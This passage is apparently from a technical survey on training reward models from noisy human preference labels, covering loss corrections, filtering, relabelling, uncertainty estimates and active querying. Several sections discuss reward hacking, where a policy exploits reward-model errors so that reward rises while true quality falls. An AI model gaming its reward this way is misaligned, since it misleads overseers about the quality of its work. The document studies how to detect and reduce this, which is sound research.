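Assuming the wrong flip rate also distorts the fitted gap, and overestimating the rate is worse than underestimating it. If the true rate is 0.2 but developers assume 0.1, the fitted gap is 1.3 instead of 2. If they assume 0.25, it is 3.1. B receives about 27% of the recorded labels, so an assumed rate above 0.27 would attribute all of B's wins to flipped labels, and training would push the gap up without limit.

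### Label smoothing and other corrections

Label smoothing looks similar but has a plus sign where the correction has a minus:

$$L_{\text{smooth}}(g) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(g) + \varepsilon\,L(-g).$$

Each label counts as 80% evidence for the recorded winner and 20% for the loser. This keeps the model from overfitting to any one label, since the best reward gap for a single label is 1.39 instead of infinity. But flipped labels already shrink the average gap, and this method shrinks it further instead of correcting for them.

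A reward model can also allow for flipped labels when predicting the rater's choice, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed that raters sometimes answer at random. The loss is then $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(g) + \varepsilon\sigma(-g)]$. The table compares all four options for a true gap of 2 and a flip rate of 0.2.

| Loss | Value at a gap of 2, label intact | Value at a gap of 2, label flipped | Gap learned from unlimited labels |
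|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.13 | 2.13 | 1.0 |
| Label smoothing | 0.53 | 1.73 | 0.6 |
| Flips included in the prediction | 0.32 | 1.30 | 2.0 |
| Unbiased correction | −0.54 | 2.79 | 2.0 |

Including flips in the prediction gives a biased loss, as Chowdhury and colleagues object, because its average differs from the clean loss. However, the correct preference probabilities still minimise that average, and the loss can't go negative.

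They tested their correction by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and they flipped 40% of 10,000 training labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with the correction, the same as with clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model first, smoothing helped. The policy's reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the correction. So smoothing may be more useful for reward models than its poor results with DPO suggest.

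The flip rate of the real human labels in HH-RLHF is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values and got the best results with 0.1. A 7-billion-parameter model then improved on its starting policy by 51% with the correction, 46% with ordinary DPO and 39% with smoothing, as judged by GPT-4. The gain over ordinary DPO was much smaller than in the test where labels were deliberately flipped at random.

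### Flips or weak preferences?

To use any of these corrections, developers need to know how much of the inconsistency comes from label flips. Raters with a low rationality coefficient, $\beta$, also choose the worse answer more often, and on most pairs the two explanations predict nearly the same choices.

| True reward gap | Share choosing the better answer: 20% flips, β = 1 | Share choosing the better answer: no flips, β = 0.5 |
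|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 56% |
| 1 | 64% | 62% |
| 2 | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | 80% | 92% |
| 8 | 80% | 98% |

Inconsistent labels may come from random errors or from close calls between similar answers. Developers can tell these causes apart only on pairs where one answer is obviously better, and preference datasets often contain few of those because both answers usually come from the same policy. Developers can add some on purpose, for example by pairing a sound answer with one that addresses a different question. If raters get 20% of these pairs wrong, the likely cause is inattention or a recording fault. Two hundred such labels would be enough to estimate the error rate to within about 6 percentage points, though an error of that size could still push a corrected reward gap well above its true value. If raters get almost all of the obvious pairs right, their other inconsistencies probably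 reflect close calls, and correcting for random label flips would exaggerate the reward gaps.

### How much noise a policy can survive

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how errors in preference labels affect a trained policy. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct, added errors to them, and used DPO to train a much smaller model to summarise posts or answer users. They scored the trained policy by how often the reward model preferred its output to the starting policy's.

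The win rate fell faster as the error rate rose. Each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The trained policy still beat its starting point with 45% of labels wrong, but not with 50%. This fits the estimate that flipped labels multiply the amount of data needed by 1.6 at a 10% flip rate, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting policy generally didn't help, and neither did dropout, a standard guard against memorising data.

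Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error: uniform flips, choices from a rater with a low $\beta$, and random mistakes in a reward model's scores. All three did similar harm at the same error rate, but they responded differently when the researchers kept only pairs with a large reward gap. A cut-off of about 1.4 discarded more than half the data but still produced a better policy for the last two kinds of error, which are concentrated in pairs with small gaps. Filtering didn't help with uniform flips, because they are equally common at every gap and the error rate stayed the same. A very strict cut-off hurt in every case because it left too little data. The filter used the true reward gaps, which developers don't have, so a practical version would probably be less effective.

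Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved when training can tolerate errors. They imagine prompts as points on a sphere, in one cluster where the first of two fixed responses is right and another where the second is right. If the clusters are far enough apart, and training stops after a limited number of steps, the model orders almost all new pairs correctly for any flip rate up to

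$$\tfrac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of labels and $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster holds together. Going from 100 labels to 10,000 shrinks the shortfall from one half about sevenfold. Looser clusters need more labels for the same protection. The result covers DPO and several related losses, and with small adjustments it also covers errors that come from uncertainty about close pairs.

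The theorem covers only the order of the answers, not the shrunken gaps between their rewards, which affect how strongly a policy favours one answer. It also assumes two clusters and two fixed responses, a far simpler setting than open-ended chat, where good and bad answers overlap. Both of its error types leave the better answer ahead on average, so it doesn't cover a shared bias that puts the worse answer ahead.

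### Filtering by preference strength

Developers who want to filter need to estimate each pair's reward gap. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, did this by training ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order. They defined a pair's preference strength as the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, averaged over the ten models. It was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though they had been trained on the opposite label.

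The measure closely tracked how often GPT-4 agreed with the original labels. In the validation set, GPT-4 agreed with the label on 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength, 54% of the pairs with a strength near zero, and 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength.

Wang and colleagues then split the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the weakest two tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. The other six tenths were useful, and reversing the labels in the weakest two made those useful too. The strongest tenth was not the best training set on its own, because the models quickly fitted it by learning superficial patterns, though softening its labels helped.

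*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) also found, on HH-RLHF, that a reward model trained only on robust pairs led to a better policy than one trained on all pairs. Both results are more persuasive than tests with artificial errors because they involve real labels. But the ten models all learned from the same raters, so a bias that most raters share can give a correct label a negative strength, and reversing that label would introduce an error. GPT-4's agreement is some protection against this, provided GPT-4 doesn't share the bias.

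A measure of preference strength that doesn't depend on the reward models would be a useful check. *ResponseRank* (2025) infers strength from metadata about the rater's response, and compares strengths only within groups of similar labels, such as those from one rater. Response time is one possible signal, and comparing each rater's times only with their own would avoid mistaking a slow reader for an unsure one.

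### A flip probability for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability $\varepsilon$ for every pair of answers. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, accounts for possible flips when predicting the annotator's choice. A small logistic regression predicts $\varepsilon$ from three properties of the answers: their length, their probability under the language model, and the score the model currently gives them. For each property, the regression uses the average for the two answers and the size of the difference between them.

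Training begins with a warm-up, in which the language model's early judgements help fit the flip predictor. The warm-up relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. The method then alternates between updating the language model and the predictor.

If the model gives the recorded winner a probability $p$ of being better, the label pushes the model with a force of

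$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon}\,(1-p).$$

With no flips, this is the ordinary force, $1-p$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it is zero, so the pair drops out. Above 0.5 the sign changes and training favours the recorded loser, so the method filters, corrects and relabels with a single formula. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.7$ and $p = 0.6$ the force is −0.21. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $p = 0.95$ it is only −0.06, so a high flip estimate doesn't easily overturn a confident prediction.

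One label per pair can't determine both $p$ and $\varepsilon$. A 74% chance of the recorded choice could mean a clean preference of 90% with a flip rate of 20%, a clean preference of 74% with no flips, or the reverse preference with every label flipped. The fit therefore depends on the limited set of properties and on the warm-up, which amounts to assuming that most labels are right. Xu and colleagues prove that the method learns the right policy if the flip estimates are accurate, but the labels alone don't guarantee that they are.

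The choice of properties also limits which rater errors the predictor can learn. The predictor is given the size of the length difference but not which answer is longer, so it can learn that raters often err when lengths differ, but not that they err in favour of the longer answer.

### Leaving inconsistent labels unmatched

SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues proposed in 2026, looks for labels that clash with those of similar answers. It works with ratings of single answers, simplified to good or bad, and repeats these steps during training:

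1. Represent each question and answer as a list of numbers, using a fixed language model, so that similar texts get similar numbers.
2. Predict a rating for every answer with the current reward model.
3. Calculate the cost of matching each recorded label to each prediction. The cost is the distance between the two texts plus the loss between the label and the prediction.
4. Find the cheapest way to match a fixed fraction $\kappa$ of the labels, leaving the rest unmatched.
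5. Update the reward model on the matched labels only.

Suppose five answers all recommend washing a wool jumper in cold water, and raters mark four of them good and one bad. If the model predicts an 80% chance of "good" for each, matching a "good" label gives a loss of 0.22 and matching the "bad" one gives a loss of 1.61. With $\kappa$ at 0.8, the method matches the four "good" labels and leaves out the "bad" one. This technique is called partial optimal transport, whereas ordinary optimal transport would have to match every label, including any wrong ones.

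Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets and kept the test labels clean. On HelpSteer, a reward model trained with SelectiveRM explained 31% of the variation in the test labels, compared with 9% for ordinary training and 28% for the best rival method. Most of the gain came from leaving labels out, since a version that did this without comparing texts still reached 28%. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with SelectiveRM scored 0.745 on a safety benchmark, up from 0.727.

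The best $\kappa$ was about 1 minus the error rate, so developers need a reasonable estimate of how many labels are wrong. The method also follows the local majority, so if four of the five raters had approved a hot wash, it would discard the one correct label. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when errors resemble a consistent pattern.

### Learning error rates from a verified set

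A verified set can show where the local majority is wrong. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to estimate two error rates for each answer: $\mu$, the chance that raters mark a good answer as bad, and $\nu$, the chance that they mark a bad answer as good. It also uses ratings of single answers and has two stages.

In the estimation stage, a small network predicts $\mu$ and $\nu$ from the text. The method converts each recorded label $r$ (1 for good, 0 for bad) into an estimate of the true one:

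$$\hat r = \frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

With $\mu = 0.3$ and $\nu = 0.1$, a "good" label becomes 1.5 and a "bad" one becomes −0.17. These values average out to the correct label. A truly good answer gets a "good" label 70% of the time, so its average is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, which is 1. For a truly bad answer, the average is 0. The method then uses optimal transport again to match the converted labels to verified labels on similar texts, and adjusts the network to make them agree.

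In the training stage, the reward model learns from all the noisy labels with a corrected loss. For a "good" label it is

$$\frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_{\text{good}} - \mu\,\ell_{\text{bad}}}{1-\mu-\nu},$$

where $\ell_{\text{good}}$ and $\ell_{\text{bad}}$ are the ordinary losses for the two labels. The formula for a "bad" label swaps the roles. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ both equal $\varepsilon$, this is the robust DPO correction.

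The researchers kept 5% of each training set as verified labels, or roughly 1,400 to 5,900 labels judging by the dataset sizes in the SelectiveRM study. They flipped some of the remaining labels and compared CleanRM with 20 other methods for noisy labels. The table shows the share of variation explained, where a negative value means the predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

| Dataset | No correction | One error rate for all answers | SelectiveRM | TrainRef, the best rival | CleanRM |
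|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Item-specific rates matter a great deal, since a version of CleanRM with one rate for all answers achieved only part of the gain. CleanRM's advantage over SelectiveRM is smaller, even though SelectiveRM uses no verified labels. On mean absolute error, at least five rivals beat CleanRM on every dataset. But that measure favours predictions close to 0 or 1, so the share of variation explained is probably a better guide to reward quality.

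The verified set could be smaller. On UltraFeedback, the benefit levelled off at about 60% of the verified set, or 3% of the training data, and CleanRM still explained more than 47% of the variation with 1%. CleanRM also improved the policies trained with it. A model trained with the uncorrected reward scored 0.665 on a safety benchmark, compared with 0.794 for one trained with CleanRM.

The proof that CleanRM recovers the true error rates requires that every answer has both good and bad verified answers close to it. A few thousand labels can only approximate that. The verified labels in these tests were also representative of the rest. If developers verified only the answers that look suspicious, the method would match ordinary labels to an unusual sample and could estimate the wrong rates. Pan and colleagues leave comparisons, the most common kind of preference data, to future work.

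### Planted flips and real errors

Most of this evidence comes from errors that researchers added themselves. The researchers know which labels are wrong, but the errors follow a rule they chose. In the CleanRM tests, the chance that a label was flipped depended on the predictions of a reward model trained on the clean labels, so error rates varied with the text in a way that a similar network could learn.

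Label errors can occur at the same overall rate but affect a reward model differently. Suppose 20% of labels in one dataset are flipped at random. In another, raters always pick the longer answer on the hardest 40% of pairs and are wrong on half of those, so the error rate is also 20%. A loss correction restores the true gaps between answers in the first dataset. In the second, the reward model learns a bonus for length, and the correction increases that bonus because it widens every gap in the data, whether quality or bias produced it.

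The results on real labels support the same conclusion. The correction achieved its modest gain on HH-RLHF with an assumed flip rate of 0.1, although Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in that dataset are noisy. If those estimates are right, then probably either many of the errors aren't random flips or many of the disputed pairs contain responses of similar quality. The strongest evidence from real errors supports relabelling, because human checkers agreed with most of the label reversals made by the filter behind Skywork-Reward-V2.

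A fairer test would start with ordinary human labels. Researchers could have experts relabel a random sample, give half of it to the methods that need a verified set, and score every method on the other half.

### Relabelling, filtering or correcting

Developers can roughly compare the options using the estimate that flipped labels multiply the data requirement by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Suppose they have 10,000 labels, of which 2,000 are wrong. Software flags 3,000 labels, and half of those are wrong.

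| Treatment | Labels left | Error rate | Roughly equivalent number of clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything and correct the loss | 10,000 | 20% | 3,600 |
| Drop the flagged labels | 7,000 | 7% | 5,100 |
| Reverse the flagged labels | 10,000 | 20% | 3,600 |
| Have experts redo the flagged labels | 10,000 | 5% | 8,100 |

Every row assumes that the developers also correct for the remaining errors and that those errors are random. Reversing the flagged labels achieves nothing here, because it fixes 1,500 errors and creates 1,500 new ones. It becomes worthwhile when clearly more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. For example, if 1,800 of 2,000 flagged labels (90%) were wrong, reversing them would leave 400 errors in the dataset, making it equivalent to about 8,500 clean labels. Dropping the flagged labels is worse than leaving them unchanged if the software flags errors no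 better than chance.

Developers can choose between these by having experts check about 200 random labels and 200 flagged ones, along with some obvious pairs:

- If raters err as often on obvious pairs as on close ones, correct the loss, with a flip rate at the low end of the estimate. Filtering out close pairs won't help.
- If errors gather on close pairs, filter out or give less weight to the closest ones. A few should stay in, since a policy often has to choose between similar answers.
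- If most flagged labels are wrong, reverse them, or pay experts to redo them where a mistake could be dangerous.
- If error rates vary with the content and the data are single ratings, expand the random sample to a few per cent of the labels and use it to estimate the rates, as CleanRM does.
- If the errors lean towards one feature, such as length or confidence, fit that feature as a bias with the help of verified labels, or collect new labels under conditions that let raters see the mistake.

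## Testing the reward model and acting while doubt remains

A reward model can still reflect a misreading of human feedback after developers have corrected, dropped or redone its suspicious labels. Developers usually check for this by keeping some labels out of training and measuring how often the model agrees with them. But if a fifth of those labels are wrong at random, a model that is always right scores only 80%. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so the test also shrinks the difference between the two models from 10 percentage points to 6.

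A bias shared by the raters and a reward model can even make that model score higher than a more accurate one. Suppose raters always choose the longer answer, which is the wrong choice on 20% of pairs. A reward model that always scores the longer answer higher matches all of the raters' held-out labels, while a correct model matches only 80%. On verified labels, the biased model scores 80% and the correct model 100%. About 400 verified pairs are enough to measure an accuracy near 80% to within 4 percentage points, provided none were used in training.

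A separate test is whether the model is calibrated, meaning that when it predicts 90% of raters will choose an answer, about 90% do. The expected calibration error groups predictions into bands and averages the differences between the predicted and actual shares in each band. If a model predicts 90% for half the answers but only 80% of raters choose them, and it correctly predicts 60% for the other half, the error is 5 percentage points.

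Noisy labels distort this test too. With a 20% flip rate, ordinary training leads a model to predict a 73% chance that raters will prefer an answer that careful raters would choose 88% of the time. The model looks calibrated against other noisy labels, and only careful ratings would show that it is underconfident.

### Rival readings and top-scoring outputs

Developers can also retrain the reward model on the same labels under a different feedback model and see which scores change. Suppose 78% of raters choose A over B, and 60% choose C over D. If developers attribute the inconsistency to a 20% flip rate, the fitted score gaps are 3.4 and 0.7. If they assume no flips and a rationality coefficient of 0.5, the gaps are 2.5 and 0.8. Both feedback models give the same order, so the choice between them mainly affects how strongly the policy favours A. But a feedback model with a term for response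 length might put D above C. Experts should look at that pair early, because its order depends on an assumption that developers can't check from the labels.

Scores also change a little when only the random starting point differs. Developers can get a baseline for this variation by retraining a few copies of the model under the same interpretation of the feedback. They need to put all the scores on a common level and scale before comparing them.

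The last test is to read the outputs that score highest after optimisation. If 64 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the model will overrate the top-scoring answer by about 2.3 on average. A reward model that does well on typical pairs can therefore fail on the outputs that the policy learns to produce.

To catch this, developers can save versions of the policy during training and have experts rate each version's outputs. If the reward keeps rising while the experts' ratings fall, the policy is exploiting an error, and developers can often identify the error by reading the outputs. For example, anyone who read the top-scoring messages of the chatbot trained on hearts would have noticed the farewells.

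### Doubt that more data would remove

If six of ten raters choose A, the Bradley-Terry gap is 0.41 with a standard error of about 0.65, so A's lead may be due to chance. If 600 of 1,000 choose A, the gap is the same but the standard error is only 0.06. The extra ratings remove most of the doubt about the average, yet 40% of raters still choose B. Epistemic uncertainty is the doubt that more data can reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty is the variation that remains. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, describes the first as the reward model's uncertainty and the second as ambiguity in the human data. Neither term covers the possibility that raters misread the answers, for example if a confident tone misled the 600 who chose A.

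Developers can estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble. They train several reward models on the same labels from different random starting points, then use the average score as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. Scores of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 give a reward of 2.0 and an uncertainty of 0.79. Comparisons constrain only the differences between scores, so two models can agree on every difference and still give the same response scores 5 points apart. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, adds a term to the loss that keeps scores centred on zero, so that this harmless offset doesn't count as uncertainty.

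A Bayesian reward model keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single best setting. In a simple version, a language model turns each answer into a list of features $z$, the reward is a weighted sum of them, and the uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = I + \sum (z_{\text{chosen}} - z_{\text{rejected}})(z_{\text{chosen}} - z_{\text{rejected}})^\top.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which represents the uncertainty before any data, and the sum runs over all comparisons. Uncertainty shrinks only for combinations of features on which the compared answers differed.

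Suppose the features are safety and brevity, and the chosen answer scored 1 higher on both in each of 100 comparisons. The uncertainty falls from 1.41 to 0.10 for an answer that is safe and short, with $z = (1, 1)$. It stays at 1.41 for one that is safe but long, with $z = (1, -1)$, and a thousand more comparisons of the same kind would not reduce it. The model can therefore flag an answer whose score depends on whether raters were rewarding safety or brevity, but not a bias that every rater shares, because that bias pushes the labels consistently in the wrong direction.

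*RewardUQ* tested three kinds of ensemble and this Bayesian method on three datasets, with base models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It counted a prediction as confident if the uncertainty ranges of the two answers did not overlap. Its scoring rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident mistakes. The Bayesian method did best in most settings, but an ensemble beat it on UltraFeedback. The size and type of the base model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that kept the base model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. The study didn't train policies, so it doesn't show which uncertainty estimates give the best chatbot.

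### The Bayesian non-negative model

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the reward from 1,024 factors:

$$r = \sum_k \theta_k \Phi_k.$$

$\theta_k$ is the strength of factor $k$ in a particular answer, and $\Phi_k$ is the weight of that factor, which is the same for all answers. Neither can be negative. Both have probability distributions. The distribution of $\theta$ represents ambiguity in the judgement of an answer, and that of $\Phi$ represents doubt about what matters in general. Training pulls most strengths and weights towards zero, so that each reward depends on few factors. If an answer has a strength of 2 on a safety factor with a weight of 0.8, and 3 on a length factor with a weight of zero, its reward is $2 \times 0.8 + 3 \times 0 = 1.6$.

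However, the labels don't identify length as a bias, and the pull towards zero mainly removes factors that explain little, so a strong length bias can remain. On test pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 with Bradley-Terry training to 0.12, but accuracy rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, still well below the 50% expected from guessing.

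For the noise tests, the researchers corrupted some of the training labels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for two small base models. GRM-SFT is an earlier method that regularises the model's internal representations.

| Base model, training pairs | Bradley-Terry, original labels | Non-negative, original labels | Bradley-Terry, 25% noise | GRM-SFT, 25% noise | Non-negative, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
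| Gemma, 40,000 | 64.5% | 72.5% | 61.1% | 65.0% | 67.6% |
| Gemma, 400,000 | 68.2% | 73.2% | 67.3% | 69.8% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2, 40,000 | 75.7% | 79.7% | 67.5% | 78.8% | 80.6% |
| Gemma 2, 400,000 | 77.5% | 79.5% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 79.5% |

The new model led in every row. With noise, its lead over Bradley-Terry training grew on Gemma 2 but shrank on Gemma. Its advantage over GRM-SFT was smaller, from 0.7 to 3.7 points. On held-out pairs from the training source, GRM-SFT was ahead in two of the four settings. In a further test with noise rates from 10% to 40%, the largest gain over Bradley-Terry training was 16.7%, at 40% noise.

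Duan and colleagues also used the model to train two chatbots and report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points across eight benchmarks. However, their averages for the original chatbots don't match the individual scores, which give gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two benchmarks account for nearly all of the 7.5-point gain. In a blind test on 50 pairs of answers, two human experts preferred the newly trained chatbot 51% of the time and the original 31%, and the rest were ties. One expert was close to evenly split, so the test is weak evidence that people would notice an improvement.

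### Choosing cautiously

An uncertainty estimate lets developers penalise doubtful answers by training the policy on

$$\text{cautious score} = r - k\,u,$$

where $k$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose answer A has a mean reward of 2.0 and an uncertainty of 1.5, while B has 1.6 and 0.3. With $k = 1$, A scores 0.5 and B scores 1.3, so B wins. A would win only if $k$ were below one third.

If the estimates are right, A still has about a 60% chance of being the better answer, and choosing B gives up 0.4 of reward on average. Choosing B still makes sense when a bad answer does more harm than a good one does good, or when optimisation has probably inflated A's mean. A cautious policy also favours familiar answers. The reward for a new kind of answer is uncertain because nobody has rated anything like it, and a policy that avoids such answers never produces the examples raters need.

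*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) discounts rewards both for variation between annotators and for disagreement within an ensemble. With 10% to 30% annotation noise, this method kept safety violations close to zero, while the other methods got steadily worse. Like the cautious scores for jailbreak prompts, the method suits questions of safety better than questions of taste.

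Cautious scoring fails when all the reward models have learned the same mistake. Five models trained on labels from the same hurried raters might score the hot-wash advice at 2.9, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.1. The mean is 3.0 and the uncertainty is only 0.1, so the cautious score is still 2.9.

Adding reward models helps much only if their errors are largely independent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, with $n$ unbiased reward models, the policy's shortfall in true reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many models halve it. But models fine-tuned from the same base tend to make the same mistakes. If each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average of a hundred models still has an error of about 0.95. The models differ from each other by only about 0.32, so their disagreement greatly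 understates the error.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several AI evaluators jointly rewarded a policy for its answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, just as it had with a single evaluator. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites evidence that ensembles help more when their members already differ before reward-model training. Developers could also include reward models trained under rival feedback models, or on ratings from people who saw more of the facts, because these are more likely to disagree where the meaning of the feedback is in doubt.

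### Correcting rewards during policy training

If developers know how often a reward model is wrong, they can correct its rewards while the policy trains. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) does this for rewards of 1 (right) or 0 (wrong). Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each question from the policy, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The correction applies CleanRM's label-correction formula to each reward. If wrong answers get a 1 with probability 0.2 and right answers get a 0 with probability 0.3, a reward of 1 becomes 1.6 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.4.

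This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, which subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so they become +1, +1, −1 and −1. The corrected rewards have an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1, and become the same four numbers. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore use either Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or a version that divides by an estimate of how much the true rewards vary.

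One study estimated the error rates of three existing reward models on items with known answers, some of which had been made wrong on purpose. It then used each model to train small policies with Dr. GRPO.

| Policy and task | Wrong answers rewarded | Right answers rejected | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, maths | 22% | 32% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
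| Qwen3-0.6B, maths | 2% | 39% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, maths | 22% | 32% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, maths | 2% | 39% | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, code | 53% | 23% | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, code | 53% | 23% | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The gains are real, but noise correction may not be their cause. The researchers used one pair of error rates for all questions, so after Dr. GRPO subtracts the average, the correction only multiplies every reward difference by the same number, 1.7 to 4.2 in these tests. Lowering the penalty for drifting from the starting policy would have much the same effect. In a test with artificial noise, the corrected Llama policy even outperformed the one trained on clean rewards, 71.0% to 65.7%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction has a regularising effect, but the usual penalty may have been too strong. Tuning the penalty for the uncorrected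 runs would distinguish the two explanations.

The version that estimates the true variation gives better evidence because it changes each question's weight. With artificial error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, accuracy was 75.7% without correction, 75.4% with the correction alone and 77.9% with the estimate added, close to the 78.4% with clean rewards. Error rates may still change during training, since a policy learns to make mistakes that the reward model misses.

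### Conflicts between the policy and the reward model

Some doubts need a person's judgement, so developers have to decide which items to send for review. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) selects items on which the starting policy and the reward model disagree. The policy writes eight answers to each question. For each answer, the method measures how many standard deviations the reward and the log-probability under the policy each are from their averages across the eight answers. The difference between these two values is the answer's conflict score. For example, an answer whose reward is 1.5 standard deviations above average and whose log-probability is 1 below has a conflict score of 2.5. A question goes to review if the rankings of its answers by reward and by probability disagree enough and the average conflict score is high.

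After collecting feedback on these items, the researchers retrained the reward model and then the policy. A separate reward model scored helpfulness at −2.3 without extra feedback, 1.0 with feedback on randomly chosen items and 3.4 with feedback on the same number of high-conflict items. Choosing high-conflict items also gave better safety results than choosing items at random.

The feedback in these tests came from a strong reward model or GPT-4o, not from people, so the results don't show how human reviewers would cope with the hardest items. The random control also did better with fewer items, which is odd if feedback is what helps. Every extra word lowers an answer's total log-probability, so the method may send some answers to review merely because they are long. It also finds no conflict if the policy and the reward model both favour the hot wash, so a random sample of items should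 go to review as well.

### Which question to ask

A question is useful if its answer would change the reward model. Suppose that on one pair of answers, every model in an ensemble predicts an even split between raters. On another pair, half the models predict that 90% of raters will choose A and half predict 10%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs. A label for the first pair can't distinguish between the models, but a label for the second favours one half of them over the other by 9 to 1. Information gain measures this difference as the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions, which is 0 bits for the first pair and 0.53 bits for the second.

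In simulations of people working with robots, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that choosing questions this way helped because it separated doubt that more answers could reduce from variation that would remain. A reward model too simple to express the person's preferences stopped improving, however well the software chose its questions. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compared rules for choosing which pairs to label, using existing human labels from HH-RLHF in batches of 50. Choosing pairs that covered many different features worked well early on, choosing the pairs the model was least sure about caught up later, and a rule that combined the two did best.

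Results with real raters are mixed. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods on crowd-sourced human preferences, and none performed better with questions it selected than with random ones. The methods assumed a single rater, so they may have treated disagreement between people as uncertainty that more questions could reduce.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had more success in *Asking Smarter Questions* by working with one person at a time. Twelve people taught a simulated robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The robot started from demonstrations that neglected one goal, such as keeping away from a person. In one condition, it kept what it had learned about the other goals, discarded its belief about the neglected one, and chose questions by information gain. In another, it told people which goal it was unsure about and asked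 them to focus on it. After ten questions, each change significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them worked better than either alone. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

The researchers told participants what to value and told the robot which goal the demonstrations had neglected, so the study doesn't test whether a robot could work that out itself. Focusing on one goal also limits what the robot can learn. If people consider only the distance to a bystander, they will always choose the path that stays further away, so the robot learns that distance matters but not how long a detour it justifies. In simulations with one neglected goal, questions with explanations improved the learned reward at first and then made it worse. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus once the robot has learned the basics.

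Questions should also be easy to answer. *CRED* (2026) generated six comparisons per task for 25 people who were teaching robots. Participants gave these comparisons a typical rating of 6 out of 7 for ease, against 4.5 and 5 for two other methods.

### Whom to ask, how, and at what cost

Whom to ask depends on the cause of the doubt. Repeat ratings help with slips and differences in taste, but only someone with better information can correct a mistake that all the raters share. Experts can be good value even when raters' errors are independent. If five raters are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right only 68% of the time. Matching one expert who is right 90% of the time takes about 40 such raters, so an expert who charges ten times as much as a rater costs less for the same accuracy.

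In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) also let a robot choose the feedback format. The robot weighs how informative each format has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to respond, and gives a bonus to formats it has rarely tried. In four simulated tasks, this method avoided harmful side effects as well as or better than the alternatives. Corrections taught the robot quickly but required constant supervision, while simple approval took many more responses. The simulated people always answered immediately and accurately, so real delays and mistakes could change which format is best.

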